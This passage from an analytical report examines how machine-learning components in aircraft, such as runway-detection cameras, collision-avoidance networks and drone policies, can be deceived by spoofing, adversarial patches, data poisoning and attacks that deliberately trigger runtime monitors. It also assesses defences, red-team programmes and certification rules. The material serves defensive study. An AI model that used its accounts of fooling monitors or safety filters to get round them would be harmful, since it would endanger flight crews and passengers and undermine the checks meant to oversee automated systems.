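The probabilities of meeting these requirements multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an analyst has the original image in 90% of cases, has time to look at it in 80% of those, and has a reason to doubt the software in 10% of the cases that remain. The analyst would examine the evidence in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 7%, of all cases. Perfect record-keeping and unlimited time would raise this only to 10%.

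Random checks can partly make up for a lack of doubt, because analysts then look at some images even when nothing seems wrong. If analysts check 5% of images at random and always recognise an altered one, an attacker who needs ten altered images has a 40% chance of being caught, compared with 5% for an attacker who needs only one.

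## Making models and their inputs harder to deceive

People will miss some attacks even when they have time to check, so engineers also try to stop false inputs from changing the model's output. They can train the model on altered inputs or prove which alterations it withstands. They can also check where a signal came from and whether it matches other sensors' readings.

### Training on the worst case

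Instead of minimising the error on the original examples, adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that give the smallest average error after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each example:

min over θ of the average, over all examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

L is the error, and S is the set of permitted changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes how to do this in practice. For each image, the software takes repeated gradient steps to find a harmful change, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered image. The theorem that justifies the method doesn't strictly apply to such networks, partly because the search finds only an approximate worst case, but in experiments the error under attack fell steadily.

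Adversarial training makes the simple runway detector harder to deceive but less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose a certain pixel is on average 0.005 brighter when there is a runway. That is a weak clue, but thousands of them add up, so ordinary training gives each one some weight. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.01 can reverse the clue, making the pixel on average 0.005 darker when there is a runway. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight of each weak clue towards zero. The detector then relies on stronger clues, such as painted markings, and loses the accuracy that the weak ones added.

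*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 defended models from a public ranking. The models classify everyday pictures from three standard collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The last column of the table compares each model's accuracy on unaltered pictures with that of an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

| Pictures and permitted change | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Ordinary accuracy lost (points) |
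|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, small total change | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, each pixel value by up to 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

Bunzel had no figure for the exact design of about half the models and used one for a related design instead. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14 points. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model, which got 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, got a quarter wrong under attack. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for an aviation model, and the federated runway study lacks the figure needed for it.

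Adversarial training also takes much more computing. If the software takes ten gradient steps per image, each takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that the cost of graphics processors often limits the method.

The most serious limit for aviation is that the protection depends on S. The National Academies found that defences against known attacks are not effective against new ones. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a defence against one kind of attack sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to another. Researchers have tried training on several kinds of attack at once, using larger models and combining models, but *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes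 the gains as limited.

Defended models can help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 image models and found that adversarial examples made on the defended ones worked better against other models. An outsider attacking a private avionics model might therefore do well to build a substitute from a published robust model.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification, which found the error in an ACAS Xu network, can also prove that no change within a stated set will make an image harmful to the model. For the simple detector, the proof takes one line. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the score can fall by at most ε·Σ|wᵢ|, which was 1.0 in the earlier example, where ε was 0.01. A runway that scores 1.5 above the threshold will therefore stay above it after any such change.

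A program can calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit in a deep network could take. These ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the program may fail to prove something that is true. An exact program avoids this by checking the cases where each unit is on or off separately. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The program can rule out most of them early, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

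Verification suits a collision avoidance network like those for ACAS Xu better than a camera model. The collision avoidance network has only a handful of inputs, so engineers can state a range for each and cover whole classes of encounters. Input ranges can't describe every possible picture of a runway, so engineers usually prove a camera model's robustness around particular test images. Those won't include the exact images the camera captures on its next landing approach.

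A small pixel bound also doesn't cover most physical attacks. A patch covering 4% of the example image changes 400 pixels by 0.5 each and lowers the score by 2.0, so the model no longer detects the runway. The proof still holds, because it only covered changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. Raising ε to 0.5 wouldn't help, because an attacker could then turn any image uniformly grey and no model could pass.

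A proof that covers patches must account for any change within a small area of the image. One method makes 200 copies of an image 200 pixels wide, each showing only a vertical band 20 pixels wide. The model classifies each copy, and each classification counts as one vote. A patch 20 pixels wide touches at most 39 bands. Switching 39 votes from the winning class to the runner-up narrows the lead by 78, so a lead of more than 78 proves that no patch of that width could have changed the result. The National Academies considered such proofs promising because a newer type of network, the vision transformer, works well on mostly hidden images. However, the proofs they describe are for models that classify a picture, and a landing system has to locate the runway's corners.

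A change in viewing angle also falls outside a pixel bound. If the camera tilts by two degrees, a point at the edge of a 1,024-pixel image moves about 18 pixels. Many pixels along the runway's edge change from white to dark, although a pilot would see the same runway slightly tilted.

### Tilting the runway

In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) looked for tilts and contrast changes that make a landing camera fail. Their system, a research model running on a computer, used a learned corner detector followed by the usual geometric calculation. They counted a position error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure.

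They compared random sampling, a gradient search and GeoRobust, which divides the range of angles into intervals. If the error changes by at most 100 metres per degree and is 300 metres at a roll of 5°, it can't exceed 500 metres between 3° and 7°. The search can skip that interval if it has already found a larger error elsewhere. The true maximum rate is unknown, so GeoRobust keeps searching every interval that would have the highest possible error at some assumed rate.

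On 100 landing images, the gradient search did no better than random sampling and often worse, because it got stuck at angles that were worse than nearby ones but not the worst overall. With rolls of up to 10° and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the median error it found levelled off at about 500 metres, while the median found by GeoRobust exceeded 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing per image. An engineer who used only the gradient search would have thought the system much safer than it was.

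Within 2,600 metres of the runway, allowing a roll of about 15° was enough for GeoRobust to find a failure in more than 90% of images. Further out, it took about 30°, which airliners rarely exceed.

These results are more useful as a guide to testing than as evidence about the safety of a real landing system. Without any tilt, the typical error was already around 200 metres, and a limit of 1,000 metres is very generous for landing. Theau and Ducoffe also assigned an error of 5,000 metres whenever the detector lost the runway, so their failures include cases where the system would have given no position. An attacker can't tilt someone else's aircraft, and since the aircraft measures its own roll, software could level the picture before it reaches the detector, though the study did not test that.

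The search also does not prove that any range of angles is safe. After ten rounds, GeoRobust had narrowed its search to less than a fifth of the original range, but an interval it had set aside could still contain the worst angle. The paper calls the region in which a search found no failure a "guaranteed robustness zone", which is too strong. It proposes passing the narrowed range to a formal verifier, and only that step could provide a guarantee.

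### Switching policies under attack

Reinforcement learning models have the same problem with new attacks, and Panda and Guo tried to solve it for their simulated drone by giving it several policies to choose from. One was an ordinary policy. To train each of the other four, they let an adversary contribute a share α of every action:

action = (1 − α) · agent's action + α · adversary's action,

with α set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. No policy was best throughout. The one trained with α at 0.3 usually kept its estimates most stable under attack, but at one strength the one trained at 0.2 did better.

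The drone chooses a policy using discounted Thompson sampling. It counts each policy's successes and failures, randomly draws a success rate consistent with those counts, and uses the policy with the highest draw. It usually picks a policy with a good record but sometimes tries one it has used little. After every step the software multiplies all the counts by 0.8, so a result from ten steps ago has about a tenth of its original weight. This lets the drone change policy when the attack changes.

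A policy is more likely to succeed if its value estimates shift less under attack. Panda and Guo measured this shift by comparing estimates from altered observations with estimates from the true ones. A simulator provides both sets of observations, but a drone under attack has only the altered ones, and Panda and Guo do not explain how it would make the comparison in flight.

The researchers compared the switching method with an ordinary agent, an agent trained on adversarial examples, and two existing robust methods, one in which an adversary sometimes takes over the controls and one in which it adds to every action. Against the gradient attack, switching raised the average reward by 50%. The number of conflict-free flights rose by about 5% compared with adversarial training and 10% compared with the method in which the adversary takes over. This safety gain is small, and if it comes from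 a single set of 100 test flights per method, chance alone would often produce a 5% gap between equally good methods. Adversarial training gave more consistent results than switching, but its routes were less efficient.

The spoofing test was mild, shifting the drone's reported position by about 0.05 units at each step while the drone tried to keep 1.5 units clear of obstacles. The study also did not include an attacker who targets the switching itself. The claim that the drone improves under attack assumes that the attack changes slowly or stays constant for long periods. An attacker who knew the method could alternate between attack strengths every few steps, before the counts had adjusted.

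### Checking where a signal came from

Message authentication lets a receiver confirm who sent a message. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message, and anyone without the key can't produce a valid one. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, began an operational service of this kind in 2025. Most airliners rely on GPS, whose civil signals have no equivalent.

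Authentication protects the content of a navigation message better than its timing. An attacker can receive genuine signals and retransmit them slightly late, with valid codes. Since a receiver calculates distance from arrival time, a delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to the calculated distance. Authentication doesn't help against jamming, and a receiver that rejects false signals may be unable to determine its position.

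Transponders are harder to change, because a collision avoidance system can't ignore real aircraft that still carry the old equipment. An attacker could imitate one of these aircraft, so the full benefit would come only when nearly every aircraft had new equipment.

A receiver can also check the signal itself for signs of spoofing. Signals from a single spoofer all come from one direction and are often stronger than real satellite signals, which are extremely weak and arrive from different parts of the sky. A sudden jump in the receiver's clock is another warning sign. A careful attacker can match the signal strength and avoid the clock jump, but needs several transmitters in different places to imitate the directions of real signals.

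Air traffic control can check broadcast positions without changing the aircraft. If several ground stations record when a broadcast arrives, the differences in arrival time show roughly where it came from. A broadcast that reports an aircraft ten miles out over the sea but comes from a car park is false.

### Two sensors and one attack

Cross-checks compare one source of information with another. In the earlier example of a false terrain warning, an airliner at 37,000 feet had a GPS altitude close to sea level. Its pressure altimeter would have had a far smaller error, and its radio altimeter, which typically works up to about 2,500 feet, would have detected no ground within that range. Software that compared all three could have withheld the warning. The manufacturer would then have to show that the new rule never withholds a genuine warning.

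Inertial sensors are a good check on sudden changes in GPS position because they receive no outside signals. However, their position estimate can drift by a mile or more per hour. After a three-hour flight, the check must allow for an error of several miles, so it would catch a jump of 50 miles but not a slow shift of half a mile. That is too coarse for an approach, where a third of a mile can matter. If the software also uses GPS to correct the drift, a false GPS position gradually shifts the inertial position until the two agree again.

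Cameras could help expose false traffic. Suppose 99 out of 100 resolution advisories are genuine and a camera detects 90% of real aircraft at that distance. If the camera detects nothing, the odds that the advisory is genuine fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and the crew should still obey it. In cloud, the camera would detect nothing whether or not an aircraft was there, so the odds would stay at 99 to 1. A controller's radar can provide another check, as it did for the A320 pilots.

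A second sensor is useful only if the same attack can't reach both. Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks on satellite navigation and on a landing camera each succeed 10% of the time, independently. If an attacker targets both, software that acts only when the sensors agree will be deceived in at most 1% of attempts. In another 18%, exactly one sensor is wrong, and the software can detect the disagreement but can't identify the false one. Most attacks that would have deceived software relying on one sensor now leave it unable to act instead. A third independent sensor would let it reject the false reading by majority vote.

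If one attack reaches both sensors, the figure returns to 10%, so an attacker will look for whatever they share. One attack reaches both when a camera system relies on the satellite position or when both calculations use the same altered runway database, much as the control centre's radars relied on the same satellite time. One patch may also deceive two cameras running the same model.

The measures differ greatly in how easily airlines could add them to aircraft already in service.

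| Measure | What can still get past it | Existing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated satellite messages | Genuine signals sent again late; jamming | New or updated receivers |
| Authenticated transponder replies | Older aircraft that an attacker imitates | A new worldwide standard and equipment on nearly every aircraft |
| Signal strength and clock checks | Carefully matched signals | Software, if the receiver allows it |
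| Direction checks | Several transmitters in different places | New antennas and often new receivers |
| Comparison with inertial sensors and altimeters | Slow changes; shared data | Software on airliners that already carry the sensors |
| Comparison with cameras | Cloud, darkness, patches | New hardware and a certified detector |
| Arrival times at ground stations | False traffic that only the aircraft receives | No change to the aircraft |

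Software that compares sensor readings looks like the best early choice for airliners because the sensors are already on board, though even a software change needs approval. Operators can also remedy suppressed TCAS advisories now by installing a newer transponder or ACAS X.

### Protecting the training data

None of these checks would find a backdoor, because the trigger is physically in front of the camera. Protection has to start when engineers collect the training images. They can record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and check it again before training. This check exposes later tampering but not an image that was already false when it arrived.

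The National Academies recommend extending the US Defense Department's zero trust strategy to all the Air Force's AI systems. Under zero trust, a network checks identity and permission for each access, even by users and programs already inside it. The Academies also advise keeping training and test data on separate networks from systems in operation. Even read-only access to this data helps an adversary find inputs on which the model will fail.

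This separation makes it harder to update a model quickly with pictures from recent missions, though such updates carry the poisoning risk described earlier. Zero trust can't fully cover public data, because outsiders created it.

Engineers can also limit how much harm each false example does. They could train 50 models on separate shares of the images and take a vote among their answers. One poisoned image then affects at most one vote, so if the winning answer leads by 21 votes, ten poisoned images could not have changed it. But each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data and will probably be less accurate. Krum, which worked against the backdoor in the engine study, also limits a single contributor's influence.

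### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can appear to work because it was tested against an unsuitable attack. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, but inputs that could deceive the model still existed. The researchers designed attacks for each of these seven defences and defeated six completely and one partly.

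The detector that found ten known camouflage patches almost without error could have a similar weakness. An attacker who knew about it could adjust a new patch to lower both detectors' scores at once. This might make the patch weaker, but only a test can show by how much. Keeping the defence secret is poor protection in aviation, since someone could extract it from a single unit.

Red teams, groups authorised to imitate an adversary, can test whole systems this way. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme for this in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). According to the announcement, most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model. DARPA's *SABER* adds that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks to military systems remain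 largely unknown.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* describes a 24-month programme managed by Bastian (2025). It has two planned exercises of nine months each, one with a ground vehicle and one with a small rotary-wing drone. The drone uses AI so that it can finish a reconnaissance or strike mission after jamming cuts off its operator. A red team tries to make the mission fail by misleading the drone's perception, and may combine physical objects, adversarial examples, hacking and radio attacks.

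Bastian scores the red team by

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. The target for the third of four experiments in each exercise is an R at least 20% above the first. With equal weights, a team that halves the drone's success rate and has T and C at 1 scores 1.2. If it halves the preparation time and does no more damage, it scores 1.5. The team could thus meet the target just by working faster, which matters in war but says little about whether a defence holds.

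The attack must also affect the AI itself. Red teams can use jamming to reach the model, but the programme does not cover systems lost to ordinary jamming. It also excludes language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

There seem to be no published results yet. Kitware, a software company, says it leads the work on physical attacks under a $4 million contract. BAE Systems received $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, according to a notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). If the programme's 24 months run from about then, it will end in early 2028.

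## Keeping the aircraft safe when the model is wrong

Robust training and sensor cross-checks will not stop every wrong output. Runtime assurance limits the damage by adding a simpler, trusted function that can override the learned component or replace its output.

The best-known example of run time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which contains no machine learning and protects aircraft from human failure. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of almost 9 g over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce the method, which works the same way when a neural network flies the aircraft instead of a pilot.

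### Propose, check, replace

The primary controller, which may be a network or a person, proposes a command. A monitor then checks whether the aircraft could still escape danger after following it. If so, the command passes unchanged; otherwise, a backup controller alters the command or takes over. The software repeats these steps many times a second.

The backup doesn't have to do the primary controller's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental. A backup that can only level the wings and climb is no use for landing, but engineers can verify it thoroughly and don't have to verify it again whenever they retrain the network.

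The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a, or 40 metres, to stop. If the monitor waits until the drone is 30 metres from the wall, braking can't prevent a collision. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its monitor usually keeps simulating an escape manoeuvre and intervenes when the simulated path comes too close to a limit.

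Designers also have to decide when the monitor should give control back. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, control may switch back and forth. If it waits for a separate condition, such as a reset by the crew, a brief problem can have a lasting effect.

### Fourteen tests on an F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of a filter that takes over gradually. The filter flew on the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 that also flew the dogfights with learned agents. It uses control barrier functions, a mathematical method for keeping a system inside a set of safe states. A function h measures the remaining margin, which is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge.

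The filter simulates a level 180-degree turn from the aircraft's current state and takes the smallest margin along the way as h. It then mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command, with λ = exp(−β · max(0, h)).

The constant β sets how close to the limit the aircraft gets before the filter noticeably changes the pilot's commands. Suppose h is in seconds and β is 0.5. With ten seconds of margin, λ is below 0.01 and the pilot notices nothing. With 0.2 seconds, λ is about 0.9. If the pilot then commands a roll towards a forbidden area at 20 degrees per second and the backup commands a roll away from it at 10, the aircraft rolls away at about 7.

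At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60°, the turn has a radius of v²/(g · tan 60°), or about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary must therefore start turning at least 12 seconds before reaching it.

A human pilot flew all 14 tests during five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024 and tried to break the limits.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
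| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Command stayed within the limit; measured load exceeded it by fractions of a g |
| Between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to fly through the ceiling, then the floor | Aircraft stayed inside, with mild bobbing near the limits |
| A boundary on the map (geofence) | Flew at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Aircraft turned and flew parallel to the boundary |
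| Combinations of these | Attacked several limits, in one test for ten minutes | Aircraft stayed inside the boundary and above the floor, with small g overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, which is slightly generous given the overshoots. These occurred because the filter limited only the commanded g, and the real aircraft followed commands less closely than the model did. The bobbing came from control shifting between the pilot and the filter. A stronger filter would reduce the bobbing but also the pilot's authority, which the team chose to preserve.

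The tests are good evidence that such a filter can restrain a determined pilot in a real jet. They don't show how it would work with a learned controller, which might issue stranger commands. However, the filter's calculation doesn't depend on where the commands come from. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft, a single point flying without wind. Singletary runs a company that develops such safety systems, so independent tests would be valuable.

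### Dangers the filter does not cover

A filter protects only against dangers that its sensors can detect and its limits cover. In some of the VISTA tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and no limit covered that. The filter didn't account for other aircraft either, so its escape turn could in principle have caused a collision. Singletary and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

False inputs can make a filter fail even when its limit is specified correctly. If a spoofed position places the aircraft one kilometre further from the boundary than it is, the filter starts its turn one kilometre late, and the aircraft can cross the boundary by that distance. If the spoofed position is too close to the boundary, the filter takes control from the pilot unnecessarily. An attacker may gain more by deceiving a filter than by deceiving a warning system, because a pilot can ignore a warning.

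The designers of Auto GCAS faced a similar problem with equipment faults. A failed inertial sensor could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, so they required the system to do nothing when equipment it depends on has failed. According to Hobbs and colleagues, such systems can check that each component still sends a regular signal and that its values are reasonable. These checks suit accidental faults better than attacks, because an attacker can choose a false value that looks reasonable.

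### Two methods for a landing camera

A monitor for camera-based landing has to check the network's output without knowing the aircraft's true position. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, the network predicts where each runway corner appears in the image and gives a standard deviation, which estimates how far off that prediction might be. The software finds the aircraft position that best fits all four corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares the results with the network's predictions. If the mismatch is too large for the standard deviations, the software rejects the image. Satellite receivers use a similar check to find faulty signals.

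*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the earlier stage, which draws a box around the runway. The method uses a separate set of calibration images to measure how far each side of the box usually falls short, then widens every new box accordingly. Almost none of the original boxes contained the whole runway, although they scored very well on the usual measure of overlap.

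| | Predictive uncertainty | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | LARD runway images: 10,093 for training, 1,261 for validation | LARD: 11,546 for training, 2,886 for validation, 2,315 for testing |
| Output | Four corners, or a rejected image | A wider box for every image |
| Guarantee | A chosen rate of false alarms, if the errors follow the predicted distributions | The box contains the whole runway in at least a chosen share of images, if new images are like the calibration images |
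| Result | Clearly separated normal outputs from ones with the far end of the runway misplaced by 184 metres | 74% to 77% of boxes contained the runway, against a target of 70% |

The corner check can't catch every error. The four corners give eight coordinates, and six are needed to determine the aircraft's position and orientation, which leaves only two to reveal a mistake. If an error moves all four corners to where they would appear from some other position, the mismatch is zero and the check passes. The study acknowledges that the check can't detect perfectly correlated errors, and it tested only artificial faults, not attacks.

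The conformal method's main weakness so far is that its target lets the box cut off part of the runway in up to three images out of ten, which is too often to rely on for a landing. A stricter target needs much more data. If one box in 10,000 may fail, the method allows each of the four sides to fail once in 40,000. Setting a margin then takes about 40,000 calibration images, and the entire test set had 2,315.

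Only the corner check works as an alarm, because conformal prediction widens good and bad boxes by the same rule without identifying the bad ones. The two methods could work together, since a wider box is more likely to pass all four corners to the second stage, where the corner check can test them.

### Why a statistical guarantee fails against an attacker

The conformal guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. Suppose engineers measure the error on 999 calibration images, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and set the margin at the 990th. The error on a new image from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th, so it has a 99% chance of falling within the margin.

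The guarantee still holds for ordinary images but doesn't cover images an attacker chooses. An attacker who finds a scene in the worst 1% can recreate it on every approach, and the margin will be too small every time.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 1% of the images come from one airport, the system could fail on every approach there and still be right 99% of the time overall, and an attacker can choose to target that airport.

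The corner check has a similar problem, because its standard deviations are reliable only for images like those in training. On other images, the network may be badly wrong and still give a very small standard deviation. Zouzou and colleagues mention versions of conformal prediction that allow for adversarial changes, but those built for changes below a fixed size would have the same limit as adversarial training.

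### A list of known mistakes

If a network has few enough possible inputs, engineers can check every one. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one advising turns and the other climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every point of a grid of encounters, compared the advice with the table the networks had learned from, and stored the right answer in a list wherever the two differed. The combined system, called a safety net, checks the list first and uses the network only if the encounter isn't there.

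The system therefore gives the table's advice at every grid point no matter how poor the network is, and a worse network only makes the list longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives for verifying learned systems more firmly than any statistical test could.

The method also prevents attackers from exploiting unchecked inputs that fall between grid points, because the software rounds each real encounter to the nearest point. Rounding is less precise than the original system's interpolation between table entries. The turning system has 41 values for the full circle of directions, about nine degrees apart. The safety net would still respond to false aircraft, as TCAS and ACAS X do.

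The claimed memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table that needs at least 4 GiB, but that table is for ACAS Xu, a much larger system. The last row below shows the memory a plain table for the simplified systems would need at one byte of advice per grid point.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
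| Share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Safety net | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Plain table of advice | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The plain table would give identical answers without a network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the larger safety net to about 20 MiB, but storing each advisory in half a byte, which is enough to distinguish all nine, would shrink the plain table to about 17 MiB. The network might save memory at full scale, where they estimate that a single part of the logic would have up to 1.2 billion states, but they haven't built that system. The method also couldn't check a camera model.

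### How false alarms add up

Suppose a landing monitor wrongly rejects one good frame in 10,000. At ten frames a second, a three-minute approach has 1,800 frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the approach is 1 − 0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 16%. If the network makes a dangerous mistake on one approach in 10,000, crews will get false alarms on more than 1,600 approaches for every approach with a dangerous mistake.

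Neighbouring frames look alike, so real errors tend to come in groups. If each false alarm lasted ten frames, the same error rate would affect only 1.8% of approaches, each for a full second. Engineers could require three rejections in a row before the monitor reacts. This would remove nearly all isolated errors and delay the monitor's reaction by 0.2 seconds, but it wouldn't help with errors that last a second.

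They can also change the threshold. If the errors follow the predicted distributions, the four-corner check rejects a good frame with probability exp(−m²/2), where m is the mismatch, in standard deviations, that triggers a rejection.

| Mismatch that triggers a rejection | Good frames rejected | Approaches with a false alarm, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 1 in 1,000 | 83% |
| 4.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 16% |
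| 4.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% |
| 5.3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% |

A monitor with a lower threshold catches smaller mistakes but sends many more crews back to manual flying unnecessarily. Raising the threshold from 4.3 to 5.3 seems worthwhile, because it removes 99% of the false alarms and the mismatches it lets through are only about a quarter larger.

But this trade-off depends on accurate standard deviations. In the landing study they were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest enlarging them by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without that correction, a threshold of 4.3 would reject one good frame in 600, and about 95% of approaches would have a false alarm.

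Auto GCAS keeps false alarms rare by acting later than an alert pilot would. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the engineers decided the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make crews switch the system off.

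Decision support has to warn earlier than that, because a person needs time to react. The outcome is less certain at that point, so the system will either give more false alarms or miss more real dangers.

### Setting off the monitor on purpose

An attacker who wants to make the system unavailable can target the monitor. To deceive the corner check, the attacker must move all four corners consistently, but moving just one may trigger it. A patch too crude to control the calculated position could therefore still trigger the check. False satellite signals could also trigger a monitor that compares the camera with GPS. As with cross-checked sensors, the crew then get no guidance rather than false guidance.

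Losing guidance is usually safer than following false guidance, but an attacker can choose when the crew loses it. An attack 200 feet above the runway, on a three-degree path at 140 knots, would leave about 16 seconds before touchdown. If the monitor keeps guidance off until the crew reset it, one bad frame can disable the system for the rest of the approach. If the monitor restores guidance immediately, the attacker can switch it on and off, which may confuse a crew more than losing it completely.

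Waiting for several good seconds before restoring guidance, and restoring it only once per approach, would limit both effects. Airlines could also record every rejection, as Auto GCAS records every activation, and investigate any airport where rejections become common. None of the monitor studies described here included an attacker who tries to cause false alarms, so it is unclear how easy this would be.

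### What a good fallback needs

An attacker gains little by triggering a monitor if the fallback is almost as good as the system it replaces. The fallback must have independent inputs, like a second sensor in a cross-check. Ground beacons or the pilot's view would qualify, though the pilot's view is no help in cloud.

The crew also have to know which mode they are in. Auto GCAS alerts the pilot when a recovery begins and ends, and shows its status on the head-up display. A landing aid should remove a rejected position from the display, because a frozen value looks like a working one. It should also show what it has lost and what still works.

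Giving pilots enough time to react is harder. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that alerts test pilots 0.25 seconds before an aircraft exceeds a sideways acceleration limit. In simulation, it kept missed alerts below the chosen rate. But a person can hardly begin to move in a quarter of a second, so a warning this late is more useful to an automatic backup.

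During an approach, engineers can give the crew more time by choosing a fallback that doesn't require a diagnosis. Above 1,000 feet, the crew have more than a minute to select another landing aid. Below a set height, they could abandon the landing whenever the model's output is rejected, whatever the cause. Some of these go-arounds would be unnecessary, so the rule works only if false alarms are rare.

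Losing part of a system is better than losing all of it. If the monitor finds only the far end of the runway inconsistent, the software might remove the distance but keep showing whether the aircraft is left or right of the centreline, provided another check supports that guidance. The VISTA filter left the pilot some control throughout the altitude test and never resisted a move away from the limit. The A320 pilots who switched TCAS to traffic warnings only kept more protection than those who put it in standby.

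Finally, the fallback should be something crews already do well, since unpractised skills fade. Pilots accepted Auto GCAS partly because it recovers as they were trained to, by levelling the wings and pulling up. Airlines could have crews fly some ordinary approaches in good weather without the learned aid, so that they have practised recently if an attack forces them to fly without it.

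## Certification and security rules

Regulators approve aircraft equipment partly on the basis of how often it is likely to fail and how much harm each failure could do. Adding a backup or a monitor lowers the estimated risk because two random faults seldom happen together. This reasoning does not hold for deliberate attacks, because an attacker could make both fail at once.

### Faults and attacks

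Suppose a landing aid gives a false position once in 100,000 flight hours, and the error is dangerous only in the last minute of a flight. The chance that a random fault falls in that minute is 1/60 × 1/100,000, or about one in six million flights. An attacker near the runway will choose that minute every time. If the attack works half the time, the risk on a flight under attack is one in two, whatever the equipment's failure rate. Engineers can't fix the calculation by adding a rate for attacks, because that rate depends on who wants to attack and what it costs them, and it could change suddenly if somebody published a method.

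Aviation has separate standards for safety and security. DO-178C, the safety standard for airborne software, is meant to minimise human mistakes in design, coding and testing. Its highest assurance level, A, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Manufacturers use the security standards, DO-326A and DO-356A, to identify threats to an aircraft, and the most severe threats require the highest security assurance level. In 2020 EASA introduced CS 25.1319, a formal security requirement for large aeroplanes, and it accepts these two security standards as a way to comply.

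The security standards cover "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which includes malware and forged data, such as a false transponder reply, but not physical attacks such as jamming. A patch painted beside a runway involves no electronic access to the aircraft, so a manufacturer could argue that the standards don't cover it. Verification under DO-178C wouldn't reveal the weakness either, because a model can misread the patch while running exactly the code its developers verified.

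Air traffic control software has its own safety standard, DO-278A. In 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association pointed out that DO-278A had no security counterpart, which would leave a gap for machine-learning tools that suggest how to resolve conflicts between aircraft.

### The industry's complaint and the answer so far

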